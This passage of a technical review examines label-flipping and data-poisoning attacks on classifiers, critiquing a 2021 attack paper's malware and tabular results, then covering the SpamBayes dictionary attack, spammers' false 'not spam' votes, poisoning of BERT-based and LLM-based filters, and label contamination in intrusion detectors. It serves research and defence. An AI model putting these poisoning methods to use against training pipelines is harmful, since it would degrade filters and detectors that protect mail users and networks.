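At a 10% budget, the ratios range from 0.73 to 1.25, which is fairly narrow for data as different as emails and pixels. At 30%, they range from 0.43 to 1.72, but most of that spread comes from the starting errors, because four of the six models were by then wrong at least half the time.

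In the most extreme case, EMBER, logistic regression misclassified 41% of the files before any labels were poisoned, when guessing would have misclassified 50%. The malware detector was already nearly useless before the attack made it worse, so the ratio of 1.10 at the 10% budget doesn't represent the loss of a working defence.

sGDS did more damage than PGA in 16 of the 18 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Its average advantage was less than 1 percentage point at the 10% budget, but 7 points at 20% and 11 at 30%. Some of this may be due to weak runs of PGA. On Skin and EMBER, PGA did slightly less damage with 20% of the labels than with 10%. The budget is only a maximum, so the attacker could have stopped at 10% and done better, which means that the search at 20% missed flips it should have found. Zhao and colleagues had run PGA 50 times and kept the best result, but Vasu and colleagues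 don't mention repeating it.

The new attack also had the advantage of keeping whichever round produced the highest error on a validation set. If the researchers reported errors on the same set, as their description of the malware tests suggests, some of the reported error is due to chance.

The 2021 paper compared its attack with PGA and with flipping the labels of the examples with the smallest gradients, but not with random flipping, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing which labels to flip.

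The text and the table also conflict on Spambase. According to the text, PGA does better, and the researchers suggest that the dataset's many features may be the reason, but in the table sGDS does better at all three budgets. For Australian, the table gives an error of 54.5% with 30% of the labels flipped, and a test of transfer between models gives 55.1% for OGDS. But a test of different flipping costs gives only 36.7% for the same attack with 207 flips, which is also 30% of the dataset. Different settings for the candidate filter might explain the 18-point gap, though the researchers don't discuss this.

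### Were the test examples new?

Those 207 flips are exactly 30% of the 690 applications in Australian. On EMBER, a 10% budget meant 1,200 flips, exactly 10% of the 12,000 files. Vasu and colleagues defined the budget as a share of the training set. If they applied that definition literally, they trained on every example and had none left for testing.

The Wine results suggest the same thing. In the transfer tests, the researchers used five types of model both to choose which labels to flip and as victims, and the attacker could flip 30% of the labels. All 25 error rates for Wine correspond to a whole number of wines out of 130, the size of the entire dataset. When the victim was an SVM, the error was exactly 30.0% in four of five cases, which is 39 wines, the same as the number of labels the attacker could flip. Across the five datasets in these tests, 23 of the 25 error rates for LightGBM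 as a victim were within 2 percentage points of 30%.

Models that memorised the contaminated labels would produce this pattern if the researchers tested them on the training examples, as probably happened with PGA. Tests on new examples could produce similar results, since averages over five tests on 26 wines each would also be multiples of 1/130, and a flexible model might get about 30% of new examples wrong if the flipped examples were close together. But such tests would be unlikely to give exactly 30.0% so often. Most likely, at least some of the errors on real data come from training examples.

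As with PGA, such a mistake would matter less for logistic regression, which can't easily memorise its labels. But the errors in the table may still differ from the errors on new data.

The artificial data are more reliable here, because Vasu and colleagues did describe separate sets of 200 training and 800 test points. On two classes with a straight boundary, OGDS raised the error of logistic regression from 4.5% to 19.1% with 10% of the labels flipped, or about 1.5 percentage points of added error per point of labels flipped. With 30% flipped, the error reached 53%. On a circular pattern, the error of a nearest-neighbour model rose from 5.4% to 15.0% and 39.9% at the same flip rates, with ratios of about 1.0 and 1.2. So the attack can substantially raise error on new examples, at least in two dimensions.

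### Malware and the choice of surrogate

The most striking result in the paper concerns malware. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released features that a detector can extract from Windows program files without running them, covering 1.1 million files. They labelled a file malicious if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it and harmless if none had. Leaving out the disputed cases made the dataset, in their words, "relatively 'easy'". The 41% error of logistic regression is therefore due more to the model, or to how the researchers prepared the features for it, than to the difficulty of the task.

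LightGBM does far better than logistic regression. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), it reached 97.87% accuracy on EMBER, an error of about 2.1%. Vasu and colleagues measured an error of 2.2% on their smaller sample. LightGBM is also the benchmark model for the dataset's successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), where it detects 94.48% of malicious files with a false alarm rate of 1%. Its results are therefore much more relevant to actual malware detection than logistic regression's.

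In the malware test, the attacker flipped 10% of the labels. Each row below gives the attack and the surrogate used to choose the flips, and the columns give the victims' errors in percent.

| Attack and surrogate | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbour | LightGBM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.1 | 18.5 | 2.2 | 47.2 |
| PGA, logistic regression | 47.7 | 19.0 | 7.8 | 48.8 |
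| OGDS, logistic regression | 49.9 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 47.9 |
| OGDS, nearest neighbour | 41.8 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 47.7 |
| OGDS, LightGBM | 48.2 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 46.1 |
| OGDS, naive Bayes | 45.4 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 48.8 |

Label flips chosen with logistic regression raised LightGBM's error from 2.2% to 29.0%, a damage ratio of 2.7, while flips chosen with LightGBM itself raised it only to 5.3%, a ratio of 0.3. Vasu and colleagues concluded that LightGBM is highly susceptible to their attack. That conclusion depends on the logistic regression result alone, since the other four attacks had ratios between 0.2 and 0.6.

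PGA's results showed that when the search is imperfect, a surrogate of a different type from the victim can do more harm than one of the same type. It is still surprising that flips found with a surrogate that could barely separate malware from harmless files would work so well, and so much better than PGA's flips, which also came from logistic regression.

The 29.0% is unusual, as a simple count shows. Before the attack, LightGBM disagreed with 2.2% of the labels. After an attacker flips 10% of them, the same model disagrees with at most 12.2%. A model trained on the new labels should fit them at least as well, so it too should disagree with no more than 12.2%. The new labels differ from the original ones on 10% of the files, so the new model should be wrong about at most 22.2% of its training files. By this reasoning, the damage ratio on training data can't exceed 2.

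The limit isn't strict, because training minimises a loss rather than the number of errors, and errors can be higher on new files than on training files. But 29.0% would require LightGBM either to fit its training labels unusually badly or to do much worse on new files than on training files. The figure beside it in the row, for the nearest-neighbour victim, is 29.1%. That may be a coincidence, but a copying error is hard to rule out. Vasu and colleagues write, in describing how errors grew with the budget, that all the attacks performed similarly against LightGBM, except that PGA did better on Skin. That fits errors of 5.3% and 7.8% on EMBER, but not 29.0%. The passage could be consistent with the table if it refers to attacks that used LightGBM as their own surrogate.

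There is a little independent evidence that LightGBM is fragile. Bhargava and Stamp found that random label flips reduced its accuracy on malware much faster than that of an older kind of boosted-tree model. But they were sorting malware into seven families, and it is unclear which labels they changed.

In the transfer tests on the other five datasets, with a 30% budget, the average error of logistic regression rose from about 6% to 50% when the attacker also used logistic regression, but only to between 23% and 33% with the other four surrogates. On Skin, flips chosen against an SVM did not raise the error of logistic regression, which was 8.3% before the attack and 7.6% after it. The logistic-regression results are more useful than those for the flexible models, which had probably memorised their labels, and they suggest that the choice of surrogate matters a good deal.

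### What "generic" covers

Only one of the six datasets belongs to any of the four applications that Vasu and colleagues named.

| Named application | Closest dataset | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Spambase: 4,601 emails | Nothing essential to the task |
| Intrusion detection | EMBER: 12,000 program files | Network traffic |
| Object classification | Skin: 5,000 pixels | Shapes, textures and objects |
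| Stock prediction | Australian: 690 credit applications | Prices and their order in time |

Malware detection and intrusion detection are both security tasks, but an EMBER example describes the contents of a file, while an intrusion detector typically examines connections between computers. Skin is an even weaker stand-in for object classification, because each example is a single pixel with three colour values, while recognising a bicycle in a photograph depends on how thousands of pixels are arranged. Australian is financial data, but approving a loan has no direct connection with predicting whether a share price will rise. Wine and Banknote don't correspond to any of the four applications.

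The attack is generic in a narrower sense. It will run on any data with two classes, and it can use naive Bayes or nearest neighbours as a surrogate, whereas PGA needs a model with a vector of weights. The experiments show that the same procedure substantially damages logistic regression on several unrelated kinds of data. This is some evidence that the attack transfers between domains, but the set of domains tested is different from the one the paper advertises.

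Vasu and colleagues limited the attack to two classes and to offline training, in which the victim model is trained once on a fixed dataset. They noted that data arriving over time would make the attack harder, because the order of the examples matters and the attacker can't see future ones. The limit to offline training excludes a spam filter that keeps learning from new reports and a trading model that is updated every day. None of the models they attacked was a deep network, the standard type for recognising objects.

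Access to labels also differs between domains, and the attack represents this by assigning a cost to each label flip. In the main experiments, every flip had the same cost, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had also assumed. Vasu and colleagues then doubled the cost of flipping small-gradient examples on EMBER. When they also doubled the budget, from 600 to 1,200, the attacker made 616 flips and the error was 48.9%, compared with 600 flips and 48.1% before. They concluded that the choice of cost function makes little difference.

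This was almost inevitable, since almost all the flips were of small-gradient examples, and doubling both their cost and the budget hardly changes the problem. When the cost rose but the budget stayed at 1,200, the number of flips fell from 1,200 to 616, and the error fell from 52.1% to 48.9%. If costs vary between examples, the sorting rule no longer works as it stands, because a low-cost flip with a smaller effect may achieve more per unit of budget than a high-cost one.

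Some labels are harder to change than others, and malware labels are a good example. To get a malicious EMBER file labelled harmless without access to the dataset, an attacker would have to change the verdicts of more than 40 antivirus vendors. The files that a detector classifies most confidently may well be those with the most obvious signs of malware, and the attack preferentially targets these files. Vasu and colleagues instead assume a malicious data provider who can edit the labels directly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi similarly describe an employee of a data provider who can access the labels but not the system that produces the features. Outsiders may have other options. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies how files that antivirus products label wrongly can contaminate the training data of malware detectors, but its attacks target chosen programs and aren't meant to raise the overall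 error.

### A similar attack on neural networks

In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) developed a closely related method called FALFA. They don't cite the 2021 paper, so their work is a partial check on it rather than a replication. Like the 2021 attack, FALFA alternates between retraining a classifier and solving a linear programme to choose the flips. For each example, the programme compares the latest classifier's score with the original classifier's. With equal costs, this amounts to the rule derived above for logistic regression, which is to flip the labels of the examples whose scores have moved furthest towards the wrong class. But FALFA considers every training example and starts from random flips.

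Chang and colleagues attacked neural networks with two hidden layers, which the 2021 tests did not include. They set aside 20% of each of their ten datasets for testing, repeated every experiment five times, and used random flipping as a baseline. With 10% of the training labels flipped, FALFA reduced accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on the Australian dataset and 10.3 on Banknote. Random flips reduced it by only 0.7 and 1.4 points. sGDS had raised the error of logistic regression by 7.5 and 8.6 points on the same two datasets.

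The victim models and procedures were different, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, FALFA's results make it more plausible that the damage reported for sGDS on these datasets was real and came mostly from the choice of labels. They also suggest that an attacker doesn't need the boosted-tree filter, at least on small datasets.

FALFA was less consistent across all ten datasets. At the 10% budget it did 7.6 points of damage on average, compared with 1.0 for random flips, but the damage ranged from 2.3 points on a dataset about yeast proteins to 11.6 on one about speech sounds. ALFA did nearly as much damage on average, 7.4 points, and far more than FALFA on the yeast data, 10.4 points. No attack was best on every dataset, even though all ten were fairly small tables of numbers. Chang and colleagues mention intrusion detection as one reason for studying the problem, but none of their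 datasets contains network traffic, emails or share prices.

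## Spam filters

In the label-flipping experiments described so far, the researchers edited the labels directly. A working spam filter's labels come from several sources, and an outsider can influence only some of them. The best-known poisoning attack on a spam filter didn't change any labels.

### Where spam labels come from

Webmail users supply many of the labels. Clicking "report spam" labels a message as spam, and clicking "not spam" on a message in the spam folder labels it as legitimate. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot that Gmail relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback". Spammers with accounts can also label messages, but only those their accounts receive.

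Many false reports are honest mistakes. In *Yahoo and their mail filters*, a discussion among network operators, one sender's customers hit the spam button more often than "delete" and then complained that the emails had stopped. In reply, Shein (2009) suggested waiting for a second complaint before treating a source as spam. Ramasubramanian (2009) answered that spammers would get around this rule by spreading their activity more widely. Some messages are also hard to label. *Shades of Gray*, a study of ambiguous email, cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of people who had opened spam said they opened it deliberately because they weren't sure what it was.

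Administrators' rules can produce labels too. *Agentic AI* (2026) traces spam filtering back to the 1990s, when administrators wrote keyword rules and later shared lists of abusive addresses. The open-source filter SpamAssassin still combines rules with a learning component, and the rules can label the learner's training examples. By default, a message is labeled spam if it scores above 12 points, with at least three from the header and three from the body, and legitimate if it scores below 0.1. These scores exclude the learner's own score so that it doesn't train on its own predictions. An outsider who can't edit the rules can still write the messages they score.

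Operators also set up decoy mailboxes, or spam traps, at addresses that no real person uses. These addresses should receive no legitimate mail, so the operator can label whatever arrives as spam. Anyone who sends mail to a decoy adds to the training data, but normally only with the spam label. The label will be wrong if someone has signed the decoy address up for a legitimate newsletter.

Some providers check users' reports before training on them. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) describes commercial systems in which staff or software review the errors users flag, and only verified ones go into retraining. Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Cloudflare, which sells email security, uses language models to find new kinds of malicious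 mail so it can update its filter without waiting for many user reports. These checks make it harder to turn a false report into a training label, although the reviewing model can also make mistakes.

### Personal and shared filters

If a filter serves one person and learns only from that person's clicks, an outsider can't label the messages it trains on. The outsider can still send mail, though, and because the training set is small, a few dozen messages may make up a noticeable share of it.

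Anyone who can create or take over accounts can try to poison a filter shared by millions of people, but each label has much less influence than it would in a smaller filter. Poisoning one percent of the training set takes 100 messages if the set has 10,000, and 10 million if it has a billion. A successful attack affects everyone who uses the filter. Shared filters have become more important since the early 2010s, when, according to *Agentic AI*, Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo came to handle a substantial part of the world's email.

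### The dictionary attack

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports the classic poisoning experiment on spam, an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail and retrains it every week or so. The attacker can send emails that end up in the training set, always labelled as spam, and wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off and see the attacker's advertisements.

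SpamBayes gives each word w a spam score between 0 and 1:

> P(w) = s(w) / [s(w) + h(w)]

Here s(w) is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and h(w) is the share of the legitimate mail that does. If the two classes are the same size, the score is the proportion of spam among the messages that contain the word. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value and combines the scores of the most significant words into a score for the whole message. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

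The attack email contains as many words from ordinary mail as possible. When SpamBayes trains on it as spam, the scores of all those words go up. The table shows the effect on three invented words in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, before the adjustment for rare words. The attacker adds 101 emails that contain all three.

| Messages containing the word | Score before | Score after |
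|---|---|---|
| 10 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 legitimate, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 legitimate, 500 spam | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Common words indicate spam about as much as before, but names, jargon and other rare words switch from indicating legitimate mail to indicating spam. This is why a small number of emails can do so much damage.

The attacker doesn't need a clever search either, because the best attack on SpamBayes includes every word that might appear in the victim's mail. Adding one word to the attack email doesn't affect any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Label flips do affect one another, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

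Nelson and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, using training sets of up to 10,000 messages and measuring errors on separate messages. One version simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word and quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. Another used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A third used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups and did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The attacks had little effect on how the filter classified spam.

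The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. The Usenet attack's 204 emails were about 2% of the messages but contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so about 86% of the text in the training set came from the attacker.

This also makes the damage ratio hard to interpret. If half of the test mail is legitimate, misclassifying 36% of the legitimate mail adds at most 18 percentage points to the overall error. The ratio is therefore up to 18 when measured by messages, compared with 1 to 2 for typical label flips. But the attacker had by then written about three quarters of the training text, so the ratio is only about 0.24 when measured by words.

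The same team tried a targeted version, meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in the email and sends spam containing them. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 target emails.

### Malicious messages with correct labels

The dictionary attack misleads a spam filter through the content of its training emails. The attacker writes a spam email, and the filter's owner or its own training process correctly labels it as spam. The attack is therefore not label contamination in the strict sense. It also falls outside NIST's broader description of label flipping, which requires new examples with wrong labels. It has more in common with clean-label poisoning.

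Nelson and colleagues deliberately excluded wrong labels. They noted that labelling attack emails as legitimate could enable more powerful attacks that would put spam in the user's inbox, but they wanted to show what an outsider could do without that advantage. Their result is good evidence that a stranger could poison a spam filter of that period just by sending email, but it doesn't show whether flipping labels works on spam. The Spambase experiments are more relevant to that question.

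### Lost mail and missed spam

A spam filter can make two kinds of error. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of legitimate emails marked as spam, and the false negative rate as the share of spam marked as legitimate. An advertisement that gets through usually wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, though a phishing email may do much more harm. Losing a job offer or invoice to the filter can be expensive, and the recipient may never know it existed.

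In *The War Against Spam* (2007), an account of Google's early filtering, Taylor and Fingal reported that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders, which they took as a sign of precision. But users who rarely check are also unlikely to notice when a filter starts losing mail. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) describes how an attacker could exploit this in an online election by poisoning a voter's spam filter so that it silently suppresses messages from the voting system.

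Overall accuracy barely reflects this kind of harm when legitimate mail is a small part of the total. If 90% of incoming messages are spam and an attack makes the filter block 36% of the legitimate ones, the overall error rises by only 3.6 percentage points.

Label flips can have the same effect on a model that classifies vehicle sounds. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), researchers relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so getting every truck wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, provided the model did no worse on other vehicles.

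The Spambase results for PGA and the 2021 attack combine both kinds of error in one number. An error of 19%, for example, could mean that the filter lets through a lot of spam or that it throws away much of the user's real mail. These outcomes are very different for someone deciding whether to keep using the filter.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which checks how each new message affects the filter's accuracy before adding it to the training set. The defender draws 20 messages at random for training and another 50 for testing, trains the filter with and without the new message, and counts how many more of the 50 it misclassifies when the new message is included. The defender repeats this with five random draws and rejects the message if the average increase in mistakes is too large.

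In tests on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each, RONI caught every attack email and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between these two values would perfectly separate the attack emails from the ordinary spam.

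The samples were very small, however. Half of the 50 checking messages were spam, and training on one ordinary spam email could reduce the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by more than 4 out of about 25. An effect that large is plausible only because the filter had trained on 20 emails. In a realistic training set, a single attack email or ordinary email would have much less effect, and the difference between the two might be harder to see. The researchers expected the defence to work with larger samples but called their results preliminary. They also did not report how often RONI would reject unusual but legitimate mail.

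RONI failed against the targeted attack because the attack emails make the filter misclassify one future message, and the defender's sample is unlikely to contain anything similar. False "not spam" votes for a single spam campaign might escape detection for the same reason, unless the sample includes mail from that campaign. RONI also relies on correct labels for the messages it uses for checking.

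Another defence reset the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" using part of the training data. Under attack, the filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so the user had to sort it by hand.

RONI interested SpamBayes users. In *interesting paper*, a message to the filter's mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

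### False votes on real mail

Operators have described actual label contamination, in which spammers vote on messages without changing them. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers used bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These false labels let the sending addresses keep operating for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This count gives an idea of the scale of the practice but does not measure how much extra spam reached inboxes.

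Google has reported similar behaviour against Gmail's filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not report that any succeeded. The post recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of known messages before release.

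On this evidence, spam filtering is the clearest case so far in which outsiders can change training labels. But the spammers' votes differ from the label flips that PGA or the 2021 attack would produce. The spammers could vote only on mail that their accounts received, always changed "spam" to "not spam", and wanted to get their own messages delivered. Their voting was closer to a targeted attack than to an availability attack.

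Their votes might still do more damage than random flips. People usually click "not spam" on messages that the filter has already put in the spam folder, perhaps with high confidence. In the earlier experiments, flipping labels far from the boundary did more harm than flipping those close to it. Zhao and colleagues also report in their 2025 survey that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduces a filter's accuracy. These results don't show what the votes did to a filter like Gmail's, which in 2018 combined a large linear classifier with a deep-learning classifier and a system that tracks senders' reputations.

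### Filters built on language models

Much of the recent work on spam filters and language models concerns problems other than label poisoning, even when it uses the word "poisoning". Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained filters based on BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. They used "data poisoning" to mean training a filter on one collection of messages and testing it on another, without altering any messages or labels. Even without an attacker, a BERT filter trained on business emails and tested on text messages caught all the spam but also marked 80% of the legitimate texts as spam.

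*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) covers evasion. The researchers left the training data unchanged and replaced letters in incoming messages with lookalike characters, which cut the accuracy of a BERT filter for text messages from 99% to 41%.

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come closer to studying wrong labels. They trained newer language models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, to detect spam and phishing. They then used the best of the three to look for labeling errors, flagging every email where its confident prediction differed from the label. It flagged 17% of a widely used collection of Enron emails and 22% of a more recent phishing collection, but only 1% of a third dataset. If those labels are wrong, many experiments that treated their email data as clean started with mislabeled training data.

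The flagged share is probably too high. The model's predictions matched 91% of the labels in its combined test set, yet with high confidence they contradicted 18% of the labels across the three collections, even though many of the labels in those collections were in its training data. A different mix of emails in the test set could explain some of this. People did not check all the flagged messages.

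The same researchers describe a scam email that the model correctly classified as spam, despite having trained on it with the label "legitimate". This suggests that what a language model learned about scams in earlier training can outweigh a wrong label. But this is a single email, and the paper places it in the test set in one passage and in the training set in another. The example also doesn't show how thousands of wrong labels that all push in the same direction would affect the model.

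Other studies test poisoning more directly, but they do not test label flipping on a mail filter. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) reports attacks that delete and duplicate the training examples of a spam filter for text messages. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes tests of label poisoning on a relative of BERT, but uses film reviews. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes poisoning a language model so that it misclassified security alerts. It also cites evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and training sets grow. If the same were true of mail filters, a provider with a billion training messages would be less safe than the percentages above suggest. But that evidence mostly concerns backdoors, and raising a filter's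 overall error may well require many more examples.

The 2008 dictionary attack probably doesn't carry over to these filters in its original form. It relied on a separate score for each word, whereas a language model interprets words in context and has already learned a great deal about language before it is trained on spam. Tang and Li also cut every message to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), so they would have discarded nearly all of a 90,000-word attack email. The attack is still relevant to simpler filters, which researchers continue to study. The text-message filter in the deletion experiments, for example, used only the presence or absence of particular words.

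Label contamination depends less on the choice of features, because a language model trained to detect spam also needs labels, and false votes can affect it if the provider trains on them. It is still unknown how much the label flips that damaged linear classifiers on Spambase would harm a language model, or whether flips chosen with a linear surrogate would harm it more than random ones.

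## Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks hostile. As with spam filters, attackers have a reason to corrupt the training data. Papers on label contamination often mention intrusion detection as an application, but the 2021 paper's tests included no network traffic. Outsiders have less influence over the labels than spammers do, because network traffic has no equivalent of the "not spam" button.

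### Flow records and their labels

Many detectors classify flow records, each of which summarises one exchange between two computers, without reading the contents of messages. Five values identify a flow: the two computers' addresses, the port number on each side, and the protocol (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning*, 2026). Software then computes features from the packets, such as the number sent each way, their sizes and the time between them. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program, computes about 80 features per flow (*Network Intrusion Datasets*, 2025).

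Researchers usually get their labels by staging the attacks themselves. CICIDS2017, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains traffic from five days in July 2017. According to *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection* (2024), Monday's traffic was entirely harmless, and the other days mixed harmless traffic with different simulated attacks. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) reports that the dataset comes with a file of flow start times and identifying values that link the recorded traffic to its labels. The labels therefore depend on who sent what and when, so nobody has to judge whether a flow looks malicious.

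The operator of a working network has no schedule of attacks to use for labeling traffic. The operator can take labels from a signature-based detector, which looks for known attack patterns, or ask analysts to investigate suspicious flows. Signature-based detectors miss new attacks, and analysts have time to check only a small part of the traffic. If the operator labels all other traffic harmless, any unnoticed attack enters the training set with the wrong label.

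### Detectors with no attack labels

Many detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses each flow record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. After training on harmless flows, it reconstructs similar flows well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual flow. Ariffin and colleagues note that this approach needs no labelled attacks but tends to fail as normal traffic changes.

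The label-flipping attacks described so far can't work on such a detector, because they need two classes and it has only one. But its training data are still implicitly labelled, because someone has decided that all the traffic is normal. If the data include an attack flow, the detector learns to accept similar flows, much as a two-class detector would if that flow were relabelled from "attack" to "harmless".

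### When attacks are rare

Attacks usually make up a small share of network traffic, so poisoning a small fraction of all labels can affect much of the attack class. Suppose a training set contains 1,000,000 flows, of which 1%, or 10,000, are attacks. Relabelling 5,000 of them as harmless changes 0.5% of all labels but half of those in the attack class.

As with spam filters, the two kinds of error need separate figures. The detection rate is the share of attack flows that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless flows that do. The table gives invented results for a test set with the same mix of traffic, assuming the detector ends up missing half the attacks.

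| | Before contamination | After contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 9,900 of 10,000 (99%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| False alarms | 990 of 990,000 (0.1%) | 495 of 990,000 (0.05%) |
| Accuracy | 99.89% | 99.45% |

The number of missed attacks rises from 100 to 5,000, but accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. The damage ratio is only about 0.9, which would look unremarkable beside the Spambase results. The operator would also see about half as many alarms as before and might mistake this for an improvement.

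Flips in the other direction can cause false alarms. If the attacker relabels 5,000 harmless flows as attacks, this again changes 0.5% of all labels, but a third of the examples in the attack class are now mislabeled. A detector that learned to flag the 0.5% of harmless traffic resembling those flows would raise about 5,000 extra false alarms, and more than a third of all its alarms would be false.

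Mislabelling half of the attacks in the training data won't necessarily make a detector miss half of all attacks. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, each attack has about as many correctly labelled examples near it as mislabelled ones, and small details of the training determine the outcome. An attacker can do more damage by changing the same number of labels to cover every example of one kind of attack.

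Some kinds of network attack are very rare. In the cleaned version of CICIDS2017 that Zaro (2026) prepared for *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, web attacks account for 104 of 1,715,197 flows. Relabelling all of them would change 0.006% of the labels, and missing every web attack would lower accuracy by at most 0.006 percentage points on similar test data. Misclassified trucks likewise had little effect on overall accuracy in *Poisoned Acoustics* because trucks were a small share of the data.

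Zaro removed each of six kinds of attack from the training data in turn and measured how often detectors still recognised it, but didn't flip any labels. The detectors flagged at least 99.9% of attacks of the kinds they had trained on, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. For the missing kinds, the average detection rate was 76% for a random forest, 40% for boosted trees, and 26% and 23% for two neural networks. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not solve the problem. Relabelling a whole kind of attack as harmless would probably do more damage than removing it, because detectors would then be trained on examples that teach them not to flag it.

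### Label flips in four experiments from 2026

Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that best separates missed attacks from false alarms. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, they trained an unusual detector, mostly in simulation. It was a small classifier designed for a quantum computer, and it had to distinguish harmless flows in CICIDS2017 from a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. The attacker, who knew nothing about the model, relabelled some of the 1,134 attack flows in a pool of 2,000 as harmless.

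| Attack labels changed | Share of all labels | Attacks missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (5%) | 2.8% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 113 (10%) | 5.7% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 170 (15%) | 8.5% | 38.7% | 2.8% |

The detector missed no attacks at the two smaller budgets but missed more than a third of them at the largest. False alarms became less common as the budget grew, because the model became more likely to classify any traffic as harmless. At the largest budget, the damage ratio is about 1.8 if we compare the models the researchers selected with and without contamination, or 1.1 if we average over five training runs.

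Chance strongly affected the results at the smaller budgets. With 10% of the attack labels changed, the selected model got about 2% of the test flows wrong, while the selected model trained on clean labels got 8% wrong. The wrong labels probably did not help, since accuracy varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting values. The model also had only 24 adjustable parameters and received each flow as four numbers, so the sudden jump might not occur in an ordinary detector.

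Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, studied federated learning, in which several organisations train models on their own data and share the models instead of the data. They split CICIDS2017 among three simulated participants, each of which trained a random forest of 100 trees. A server combined all the trees and classified each flow by their vote. One dishonest participant flipped a random 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels.

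The combined detector's accuracy hardly changed, from 99.96% without an attack to between 99.94% and 99.96% with one, even though the largest attack changed about 20% of all the labels, assuming the participants had equal amounts of data. The 200 trees trained on clean data outvoted the 100 trained on poisoned data. The dishonest participant mostly damaged its own model, whose accuracy fell to 99.82%, 97.65% and 84.33% in the three attacks.

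Muallem and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates only for the case without poisoning, in which the participants' own models averaged 99.85% detection and almost no false alarms. For the other cases, the overall accuracy still limits how high the rates of missed attacks and false alarms could have been. If 20% of the test flows were attacks, as in the full dataset, an overall error of 0.06% means that the detector missed at most 0.3% of attacks and falsely flagged at most 0.08% of harmless flows.

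The 84.33% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the stated method. If a random 60% of the labels are wrong, most examples of almost every kind of traffic are mislabeled, and a forest trained on them should be wrong far more often than right. Perhaps the poisoning changed only the labels of attack traffic. A model that then missed most attacks would still be right about the harmless traffic, which is roughly 80% of the total. The result also comes from a single run.

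The result depends on voting, and Muallem and colleagues expect more damage when the server averages the participants' model weights, as is common in federated learning. In an image study, *Federated Art Chase* (2026), label flips had little effect under averaging until they covered most of the images in a class, which gives some reason to doubt that expectation.

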